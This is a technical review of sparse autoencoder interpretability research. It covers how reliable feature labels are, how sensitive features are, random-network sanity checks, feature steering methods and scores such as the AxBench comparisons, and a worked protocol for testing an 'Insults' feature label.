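A label's reliability depends on the excerpts used to write it. The strongest activations are a small and unusual part of a feature's activity, so a label that fits them may not fit the weaker ones. Some pipelines therefore add excerpts with weaker activations. The excerpts also come from general text, so the label may not hold in a specific setting. For example, a feature that responds to insults on web forums might respond, in transcripts of council meetings, to speakers who address an official by name.

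Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *SAEVerbalizer* that Neuronpedia's labels vary substantially in reliability. To use the labels as training data, they first had a language model judge whether each feature's excerpts share a coherent pattern, whether the label is specific, and whether the excerpts consistently support it. They also cite earlier work showing that labels can be too broad or fail to distinguish one feature from another.

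### Choosing features by hand

Feldman and colleagues choose among the highly ranked features by hand, using the Neuronpedia descriptions, some of which refer to specific linguistic markers and others to broad topics. The researchers don't report a second rater or a rule for weighing a feature's rank against how well its description fits, so another researcher could pick three different features from the same list.

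Researchers must use judgement to choose which aspect of civility to study, but they can test whether a feature responds to insults. None of the later scores in the procedure would reveal a wrong label, because they measure how well the activations align with the feature's direction and how fluent the text is, not whether it contains insults.

The Marxism feature from the political advertisements has the full description "References to Marxism and Leninism, particularly focusing on revolutionary theory and practice". American campaign advertisements rarely discuss revolutionary theory, so the feature may separate the parties for another reason, such as because it activates weakly on mentions of working families. A researcher could check this in a few minutes by reading the advertisements that activate it.

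### Precision and sensitivity

Precision, which Templeton and colleagues call specificity, is the share of a feature's active cases in which the concept is present. Sensitivity is the share of cases containing the concept where the feature is active. Here are invented counts for 1,000 council comments.

| | Insult present | No insult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Feature silent | 73 | 897 | 970 |
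| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 30 comments that activate the feature, 27 are insults, so precision is 90%. There are 100 insults in total, so sensitivity is 27%. Someone who reads only the comments that activate the feature will find the label convincing and never see the 73 insults that didn't activate it.

The usual scores also hide the problem. A typical test uses 50 excerpts that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not. With these counts, a scorer that recognises insults perfectly would correctly predict the feature's activity on about 45 of the active excerpts and 46 of the inactive ones, because few inactive comments contain an insult. The label would score 91%, although the feature does not activate on almost three quarters of all insults.

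*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests on a large scale whether features activate on texts similar to those already known to activate them. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 short excerpts that activate it, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of these activated the feature. They did not give GPT-4.1-mini the feature's label, because a bad label could make a good feature look insensitive. In early trials, including the label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

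In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Low sensitivity could also result from new texts that don't resemble a feature's real activating excerpts, so human raters compared the two without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples.

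That makes about 6% of well-labelled features insensitive, but the figure covers only the easier cases. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own excerpts, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled. In a separate set of smaller SAEs, excluding the second group raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of the excluded features may need more context than the ten tokens before the active one. A sarcasm feature could easily be among them, so the 6% is a poor guide to how sensitive it would be.

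Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries. It was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million, as one would expect if specific features absorb cases from general ones.

This study also measures sensitivity only on texts similar to the feature's own examples. A feature for insults aimed at politicians could score 1.0 and still miss most insults between neighbours. To measure how much of the broader concept of insults the feature covers, a researcher needs comments that people have labelled for insults, chosen regardless of whether they activate the feature.

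### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Even a label with perfect precision and sensitivity describes only the text that activates a feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about business and competition and raises the probability of war-related words. Its role makes sense only when its inputs and its effect on the output are considered together, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

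They propose two ways to describe the output side. The cheaper one multiplies the decoder direction, after normalisation, by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(dᵢ)

One method only compares weights, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. A language model then writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The other method intervenes on the model by clamping the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts, and records which token scores change most.

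Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, they steered the model with the feature and with two random features, and a judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

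Descriptions based on activating excerpts usually did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds gave the best results on both. Both tests are lenient, though. Describing the "Insults" feature as "angry language" would probably pass both, because the only comparisons are with neutral sentences and two unrelated features.

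The researchers also compared input-based and output-based descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23 the two described different but compatible aspects. So even when a feature has good descriptions, its input label may not describe its effect on the output. This may be one reason why steering with "Insults" changed the council member's position on leaf blowers before it changed the tone.

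Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, analyze features without using any text. They compare a feature's encoder weights, which determine what activates it, with the model's input embeddings to find the tokens most likely to activate it. They then compare its decoder direction, which determines what it adds, with the output matrix to find the tokens it promotes. They count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in embedding, and if its scores concentrate on a few tokens.

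On the output side, an average of 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met all three conditions. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set so that half the features in one layer would pass each condition. The differences between layers are more robust. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers tended to match input tokens, while those in late layers tended to match output tokens, so describing features only by their effect on output would miss much of what the early ones do.

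Liu and Deng ablated semantic features and compared each with an ablated non-semantic feature of matched size that was active at the same position. Ablating the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than ablating the non-semantic one did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. This is partly due to arithmetic, since removing a vector that points towards a token's output weights tends to lower that token's score.

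A feature that fails these conditions can still have a clear meaning. Sarcasm has no vocabulary of its own, so a sarcasm feature would probably not promote a coherent set of tokens. Liu and Deng also point out that a feature can influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, and a list of promoted tokens would not show this effect.

Meng and colleagues generate labels from the decoder direction. They add the direction to a language model's activations and fine-tune the later layers to produce the matching Neuronpedia label. In two broad samples of features not used in training, their best model's labels matched Neuronpedia's for 52% to 56% of features. Matching labels can still be wrong, because the model learned from labels of the same kind. A mismatch doesn't show which label is wrong, but it takes little work to find and suggests that the feature needs a closer look.

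### Features that follow words

Labels probably go wrong most often because the feature responds to words that tend to accompany the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies features that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers often find these features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text, much as Feldman and colleagues compare civil and uncivil comments. But step-by-step solutions contain many phrases such as "wait" and "let us consider".

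Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the largest standardised gap in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted the tokens or short phrases that most strongly activated each feature into passages of general web text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. Those figures include small effects and are based on the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations that used Gemma 3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect.

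Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each of the 248 features in these combinations that had not responded to inserted words might detect. It then looked for errors by writing texts without reasoning that contained the suspected pattern and by paraphrasing reasoning that had activated the feature. A text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it activated the feature at more than half its maximum on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

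The procedure allowed up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three false alarms and three misses. A persistent search might find that many errors even for a feature that is usually right, so the result shows that every feature could be made to fail, but not how often it would fail. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning may be spread across many features, and testing features one at a time cannot rule this out.

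They offer a simplified model of why SAEs might favour words over meaning. Suppose the activation for a piece of reasoning is

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and g is random variation spread over k − 1 other directions, which stands for the many ways to phrase the same reasoning. The dictionary has a feature for every direction. A sparsity penalty with price λ then reduces each coefficient by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that.

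If a = b = 1, with 100 directions of variation and λ = 0.4, the cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8. The other coefficients have a typical size of only 0.1, so about 95% of them fall below the threshold of 0.2 and become zero. The code keeps 64% of the cue's squared length and about 1% of the variation's, although both started out equally large. A real SAE can learn other directions, so this example only illustrates the pressure. The same pressure would apply to condescension, which people can express in many ways, if it often came with a stock phrase such as "with all due respect".

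A feature can respond to particular words and still match its label. For example, inserting "idiot" into a comment should activate an insults feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature's label determines which changes to the text it should stay active through. A feature labelled "condescension" should stay active when the words change, as long as the condescension remains, but one labelled "the word idiot" need not.

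When a label fails, the researcher can often revise it. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi proposed counterexample-guided revision in 2025, and Lamsiyah and colleagues list it among the methods that turn a label into a testable hypothesis. For example, if the "Insults" feature is active on "he called me an idiot, and I want an apology", the label could become "insulting words, including quoted ones". The researcher then needs to test the new label on new texts, because it was written to fit the examples that prompted the revision.

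### High scores from random networks

Meaningless features can also get good label scores, which makes a good score less convincing. Two studies tested this by replacing different parts of the system with random numbers.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In another, the encoder's directions stayed random. They labelled 200 features per SAE and scored each label on 50 excerpts that activated the feature and 50 that did not. Heap and colleagues instead trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights and 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

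| Random part | What training could still change | Label scores |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions, loosely fixed | The encoder, and the decoder within limits | Average of 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal SAE |
| Encoder directions, fully fixed | Activation thresholds and the decoder | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
| The language model | The whole SAE | Close to those for the trained model in larger Pythia models |

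The first row is less damaging than it looks because a label score depends on when a feature is active. The encoder determines that, and training could freely change the encoder. Training could also change the decoder somewhat. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen perpendicular direction, far above the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in Gemma 2 2B. The second row is the fairer test of labels, and the random features did much worse on it.

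The probing results are more worrying for anyone who ranks features. Korznikov and colleagues picked the single feature that best separated two classes and trained a classifier on it. At one sparsity level, the classifier reached 0.70 accuracy with a feature from the normal SAE and 0.65 with one from an SAE with a random encoder. Guessing would give 0.50. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, some will match a concept fairly well by chance. Searching that many features can produce both a high rank and a plausible label, so together they are weaker evidence than they seem.

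An SAE can also reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. They describe their work as a criticism of the metrics, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

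At least part of the explanation for Heap and colleagues' result is that even in a random model, a word enters with the same vector each time. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for that word, and a label such as "the word shame" will be correct. To check for this, they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers. In random models, features stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens, so their labels, though accurate, described simpler things.

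Earlier results were more favourable to label scores. Bricken and colleagues found that the scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also found that random models scored lower at the smaller sizes they tested. Heap and colleagues mention that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suspect that language is different because rare words already carry distinct meanings before any model processes them.

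Counting the words that activate the "Insults" feature can show whether its label is too broad. If nearly all of its activity falls on "idiot", the label should be "the word idiot", no matter how well "insults" scored.

### A protocol for the "Insults" label

Lamsiyah and colleagues regard a label as weakly supported if it rests on selected examples, and moderately supported if it predicts the feature's activity on unseen texts. Strong support requires counterexamples, hard negatives (texts that resemble examples of the concept but lack it), and evidence that the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones. Random text is too easy a test because almost any label will correctly predict that the feature is inactive on unrelated text.

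The researcher should write the test texts before looking at how the feature responds to them, and set the threshold for "active" in advance.

| Test text | Insults the listener? | What a wrong response would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "He called me an idiot, and I want an apology." | No | The feature responds to insulting words in any context |
| "This budget is a failure, and I will oppose it." | No | It responds to disapproval |
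| "The garbage trucks came late again." | No | It responds to words that are sometimes insults |
| "A child could run this department better than you." | Yes | It needs particular words |
| "Thank you for another masterclass in doing nothing." | Yes | It misses sarcasm |

The last two are paraphrases that keep the insult but change the words. It is best to make them in pairs, by rewriting a real comment without changing its topic or length. Each pair should also have a partner that keeps most of the words but removes the insult. If the feature's activity follows the words in one case and the insult in the other, the label needs to be narrower.

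Rates are more useful than a list of failures, because a determined search will find failures for almost any feature. The samples don't have to be large, but small ones give uncertain estimates. If 45 out of 50 comments that activate the feature contain an insult, its precision is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%. Measuring sensitivity requires a separate sample of comments that contain insults, chosen without reference to the feature.

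A second rater who can't see the feature's activation should judge whether each text contains an insult. The same rater can also repeat the selection step by reading the comments that activate each candidate feature, with the labels and ranks hidden, and deciding whether the feature fits an aspect of civility. The set should include a few low-ranked features as decoys. If the rater accepts the decoys about as often as the real candidates, the apparent match between feature and concept comes mostly from the reader's interpretation.

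Raw agreement can be misleading when most candidates are irrelevant. Suppose two raters judge 40 features, each accepts 10, and they agree on 34. Agreement is 85%, but two people who accepted a quarter of the features at random would already agree on 62.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.6

The six disagreements are worth discussing before anyone steers the model. For example, one rater may have counted sarcasm as an insult while the other did not. The researcher would then have to define the concept more precisely before choosing a feature for it.

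## Editing a feature and scoring the result

To find out whether a feature affects what the model writes, a researcher has to edit it while the model runs and compare the outputs.

### Four edits

The common edits all replace a feature's activation zᵢ with a new value zᵢ′ and leave the other features unchanged. The decoder's output then goes from *â* to *â* + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ. Adding back the reconstruction error, *a* − *â*, gives

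a′ = â + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ + (a − â) = a + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

so the edit moves the activation along the feature's decoder direction and changes nothing else at that layer. The last column applies each edit to the insults feature in the toy dictionary, where *a* = (2.1, 0.1), zᵢ = 2.1 and dᵢ = (1, 0).

| Edit | New value zᵢ′ | Edited activation | Toy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 | a − zᵢdᵢ | (0, 0.1) |
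| Mean replacement | m, the feature's average over many texts | a + (m − zᵢ)dᵢ | (0.5, 0.1) for m = 0.5 |
| Clamping | c, a fixed value | a + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ | (4, 0.1) for c = 4 |
| Steering | zᵢ + s | a + s·dᵢ | (3.1, 0.1) for s = 1 |

Mean replacement suits a feature that is active almost everywhere, because zero would be an unusual value for it and could disrupt the model for that reason alone. A rare feature has a mean close to zero, so replacing its value with the mean is nearly the same as setting it to zero.

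In the last row, zᵢ cancels out, so Feldman and colleagues steer without running the SAE, using only one column of the decoder matrix. But the first steps of the procedure still depend on the encoder to select a feature, because the feature's rank in the probes and the excerpts used to label it both depend on when it is active.

This also means that some faults in a feature don't affect steering. If an insults feature fails to activate on the word "idiot" because of absorption, steering with it has the same effect as steering with one that does activate, provided their directions are the same.

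### Why the error has to stay

If the researcher passes on the decoder's output without adding back the reconstruction error, the activation changes from *a* to *â* even when the edit has size zero, and that change alone can alter the model's replies.

The steering formula in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error. The paper's comparisons between features at the same layer are still fairly safe, because the error is left out for every feature. Comparisons with the ordinary model are less safe, so a researcher who can't restore the error should use the model with an unedited reconstruction as the baseline.

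### Choosing the strength

The same push can be large for one token and small for another, because activations differ in length. Feldman and colleagues therefore set

s = α‖a‖

where α is the steering factor. With α = 0.2, the push is 20 for an activation of length 100 and 60 for one of length 300. This makes strengths easier to compare across layers and models. With unscaled strengths, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that only 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model failed to respond within the range of strengths, against 46% at layer 36.

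Feldman and colleagues took 300 texts from each of their three datasets and steered the reply to each text at 25 values of α, from 0 to 1.2. With 81 features, this produced 607,500 replies. They needed an automatic score to decide which features to use.

### Scoring intensity and coherence

The first score measures how closely the activations for a reply align with the feature's direction. For a reply of M tokens, the intensity is the average cosine

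I = (1/M) Σₜ (a′ₜ · d) / (‖a′ₜ‖ ‖d‖)

For two features, the authors print replies at three strengths, each to a single text.

| Feature | α | Intensity | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults (Qwen2.5 7B, layer 15) | 0 | −0.016 | Thanks the caller and backs the leaf-blower ban |
| | 0.2 | −0.010 | Courteous, but argues against the ban |
| | 0.5 | 0.059 | Mocks the caller |
| Marxism (Gemma 2 9B, layer 20) | 0 | 0.014 | Praises a governor's record on schools and health care |
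| | 0.2 | 0.044 | Praises the governor for fighting for the working class |
| | 0.35 | 0.082 | Calls for support in a "fight against capitalism" |

The formula contains a′, the symbol for edited activations, but these values are too low to have been computed from edited activations. If the direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to the original activation, an edit with α = 0.5 produces a cosine of 0.45 whatever the model writes, but the reported value is 0.059. The researchers probably ran the finished replies through the model again without the edit. This method is better because the score can then rise only if the text itself has changed.

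Intensity is not an independent test of a feature's meaning, because it uses the same direction as the edit. If the "Insults" feature actually tracked second-person address, steering would fill the replies with "you" and "your", the activations would align with the direction, and the intensity would rise as it would for a real insults feature. The intensity can also change very little when the meaning of a reply changes a lot. In the insults example, the council member's position reversed between α = 0 and α = 0.2, while the intensity rose by only 0.006.

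Steering with the Marxism feature worked better. The replies visibly moved toward the feature's label, even though it was doubtful whether the feature responded to Marxism in American campaign advertisements. These findings are compatible because steering doesn't depend on what activates the feature.

To compare features, Feldman and colleagues average the intensity at each α, fit a straight line to the averages, and compute

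I* = |β̂₁| · R / MAE

where β̂₁ is the slope of the line, R is the difference between the highest and lowest average, and MAE is the mean absolute distance of the averages from the line. The score is high if the intensity rises steeply, far and in proportion to α. They show three typical curves from Gemma 2 9B: a steady rise, a late jump after a stretch with no response, and a flat line. Invented numbers show how the formula treats them.

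| Curve | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 4.2 |
| Late jump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Flat | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

The first two curves end at the same intensity, but only the steady one lets an experimenter produce mildly, moderately and very insulting versions of a reply. With the late jump, nearly every reply is either unchanged or extreme. With the flat curve, there is no treatment to study. According to the paper, if intensity does not keep up with α, the intervention is more likely to be strengthening other, correlated concepts.

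The formula has two weaknesses. It takes the absolute value of the slope, so a feature whose intensity falls as α rises can score as well as one whose intensity rises. It also divides by the distance from the line, so a perfectly straight curve would score infinitely high even if its slope were tiny.

The second score measures whether the text is still usable. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rates each reply from 0, for text that no person would write in that context, to 3, for fluent text that fits the input. The prompt tells it to ignore profanity, aggression and tone, since an insults feature should not lose points for producing insults. J* is the average rating over all values of α, and the final score is the product

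IC = I* · J*

The product is necessary because a feature that does nothing leaves the text fluent and gets an excellent J*.

### Scores by depth

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.16 | 4.20 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 3.38 | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.94 | 3.96 | 3.27 |

The middle layer has the highest average IC in all three models. Nearly all of this advantage comes from intensity. Average I* ranges from 0.37 to 1.71 across the nine cells, while average J* only ranges from 2.25 to 2.59. J* may vary so little partly because the researchers removed invalid replies before computing these averages, which excludes the worst texts for any feature that often makes the model produce invalid replies.

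Each cell averages only nine hand-picked features, and the features differ at each depth. The pattern is consistent enough to make a middle layer the sensible place to start, but it doesn't show that any particular concept is easiest to steer there.

### Feature steering against prompts and other methods

A high IC score means that a feature is better than other features, but it doesn't show that features are a good way to control a model. Feldman and colleagues report no comparison with the obvious alternative of prompting the model, for example by telling it to answer rudely.

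Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared feature steering with prompts, fine-tuning and several directions learned from labelled text. They used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from Neuronpedia's labels for the SAE features. For every concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring the concept into the answer. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the concept is present (C), whether the answer is related to the instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

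3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is 1.5 for ratings of 1, 2 and 2, and zero if any rating is zero. A method therefore can't succeed by repeating the concept and ignoring the instruction. For steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on five of the instructions, and scored it on the other five.

They also tested most of the methods on detecting the concept in text. These are averages over the four layers.

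| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the mean activations of texts with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
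| SAE feature chosen by AUROC on labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Dense probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting beat the SAE feature on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half. Choosing the SAE feature by its AUROC on labelled texts, which measures how well it separates two classes, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The dense probe had nearly the best detection score in the table and the worst steering score. A direction can separate texts well by picking up any reliable trace of the concept, including traces that don't influence the next word.

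The concepts came from the SAE features' own labels, so accurate labels should have given the SAE an advantage. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many labels were wrong or too shallow, because the labelling pipeline tends to describe single tokens and miss abstract patterns. Poor labels therefore explain part of the SAE's low score.

The type of edit also mattered, with steering by addition scoring 0.165 and clamping 0.088. The gap is surprising because clamping a silent feature to *c* is the same as steering it with s = c, and most features are silent on most tokens. The paper's printed formula for clamping may explain part of the difference. It subtracts the encoder's raw product, before the bias and the threshold, whereas an ordinary clamp subtracts the feature's activation. On silent tokens, that product can be negative instead of zero, which would make the edit larger than intended.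 The low score is therefore weak evidence against clamping in general.

### Features that detect and features that write

Arad and colleagues argue that feature steering did badly in AxBench because the benchmark used many features that could never have worked. They use two scores to separate two roles a feature can play, and both scores start from the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most.

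The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, the researchers push the feature hard while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the best-placed of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction. With p for that token's probability, r for its rank and |V| for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

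and take the increase in P over the unsteered model. A token with a probability of 0.8 at the top of the ranking gives a P of about 0.8.

Two features in Gemma 2 show the difference between a feature that mostly reflects the input and one that affects the output. A layer 8 feature that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it has no visible effect at moderate strengths, and at a high strength the model repeats "school", as if continuing from "primary". A layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with it at a suitable strength, the model writes a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

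In a random sample of 100 features from every layer, those in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored highly on both.

Discarding features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average number of target words per text by about 0.4, from between 0.5 and 0.6. This test is somewhat circular, since the target words are the same 20 tokens that define the output score. AxBench is a better check because a judge looks for the concept in the text.

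| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features in the original AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features in the repeat, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA in the original AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt in the original AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but filtering accounts for only part of it. At layer 31, three quarters of the increase appeared before any filtering, when they repeated the experiment with newly drawn instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At layer 20, filtering accounted for most of the increase. The comparison with the other methods is also uneven, because the filtered average covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the LoRA and prompting averages cover all 500. The filtered average is therefore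 less useful to a researcher who needs one particular concept, since its feature may not pass.

Features with a high output score directly promote a set of words. Features in the middle layers score low, yet Feldman and colleagues got their best results there. Both can be true if middle-layer features act through later layers, so that a push toward sarcasm changes the reply without making any fixed list of words more likely. In that case, filtering by output score would discard good candidates for a study of civility. Testing a few low-scoring middle-layer features before dropping them would reduce that risk.

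### Whether interpretable dictionaries steer better

Using an SAE whose features have accurate labels might avoid the problem. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 90 SAEs, with five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three models. They gave each SAE a label score and an AxBench steering score based on 100 of its features.

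The two rankings agreed only weakly. Kendall's τ was 0.30, on a scale from −1 (every pair of SAEs is in opposite order in the two rankings) to 1 (every pair is in the same order). Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with τ = 0.54 at about 50 active features per token, and disappeared for the densest. These results compare whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether the feature with the best label within a dictionary also steers best.

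Wang and colleagues also propose another way to select features. They amplify a feature and measure how much the model's next-token prediction changes, using

C = −(1/k) Σ log p

over the *k* most likely tokens. For k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 give a C of 1.04, while 0.9 and 0.05 give 1.55. They rank features by the size of the change in C and ignore its sign.

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
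|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both methods help, and the change in C helps more. However, the researchers divided the ranked features into tiers, scored steering with each tier, and kept the best one for each SAE, so some of the gain comes from choosing after seeing the results. The measure also finds features with a strong effect without considering any concept, so anyone using it still has to check that the effect is the right one.

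The link between interpretability and steering reportedly vanishes after selection (τ = −0.07). But this figure relates the label scores to the percentage improvement from selection, not to the steering scores of the selected features. An SAE that already steers well has less room to improve in percentage terms. The better-labelled SAEs could therefore still steer better after selection, so the result doesn't show that labels are irrelevant for the strongest features.

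### Better labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the labels instead. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", and relabeled features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others. They kept the 50 best matches and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, choosing a separate strength for each feature. On several forums, the AxBench scores were about as high as those reported for LoRA. They were still below those for prompting, although the gap had mostly closed on the concept rating alone.

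Their procedure included a filter based on the output score, but removing it made little difference. Features chosen without the filter also steered better than random features, even under their old Neuronpedia labels. This result conflicts with the view of Arad and colleagues that activations are a poor guide to steering, and it is the most encouraging one for a procedure that starts from labelled texts. It also seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing features by AUROC did not help.

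The difference may come from how the concepts were chosen. Wu and colleagues needed a feature for each of 500 given concepts, even if the best candidate was poor. Jørgensen and Hansen could search all tags and features for the closest matches, and they excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts. A popular topic with its own vocabulary is also easy to match with a feature. Civility is not that kind of topic, so the result is more likely to hold for a feature for noise complaints than for one for condescension.

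Choosing only the top features by a statistical score can also miss useful ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features whose directions lie close to a probe's direction often steer about as well as the top-ranked ones. If a dictionary has split insults into a dozen features, several are therefore worth testing, including some that ranked low because the weight went to a near-duplicate. Researchers can also choose features by attribution, which estimates an edit's effect from gradients.

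### The case against relying on steering

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, doubt that feature steering is dependable enough for AI safety. They repeated the main Claude 3 Sonnet demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers, and got the same basic results. Turning up a coffee feature from layer 18 changed the model's response to "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Turning the same feature down stopped the model from answering "coffee" to a prompt about a Swedish breakfast drink grown in Brazil.

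Other features were less specific. A layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and prompted the model with a funeral scene, the model wrote "casket". Another feature, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded to the word "exposure" in a passage about photography, and suppressing it affected the output there too. The steering strength needed varied widely. A coefficient of 2 was enough for the coffee feature, while a list-making feature needed 5 on one prompt and 15 on another. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to make the output chaotic in early ones, and often had little effect in late ones.

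Some of this sensitivity may come from the type of edit. As they describe it, they add to the feature's activation a multiple *c* of itself, so that

zᵢ′ = (1 + c)zᵢ

A feature that is inactive on a token stays inactive at any strength, and the effect depends on how active the feature already was. With c = −2, the activation becomes negative, a value that an SAE with the usual activation functions never produces. Adding a fixed amount instead would remove the dependence on the feature's activation, though later layers could still respond differently in different contexts.

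The paper gives examples of failures but no failure rates. It argues that a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern in a safety-critical setting. That is reasonable when the goal is to stop a model from ever discussing a dangerous subject. Rates matter more when a researcher is producing texts for an experiment, because the researcher can discard bad replies.

Better selection answers some of these objections but not others.

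| Objection | Does better selection answer it? |
|---|---|
| Many features have no useful effect | Largely: output scores, the change in C and I* all identify weak features before the main experiment |
| Labels are wrong, as with coffee and coffins | Partly: hard negatives expose the error, and the researcher can relabel or drop the feature |
| Each feature needs its own layer and strength | Partly: a researcher can tune both on separate prompts, but has to repeat this for every feature |
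| The effect changes with the context | No: a feature that works on the tested prompts can still fail on new ones |
| Prompting works better | No: it remains ahead in every AxBench comparison |

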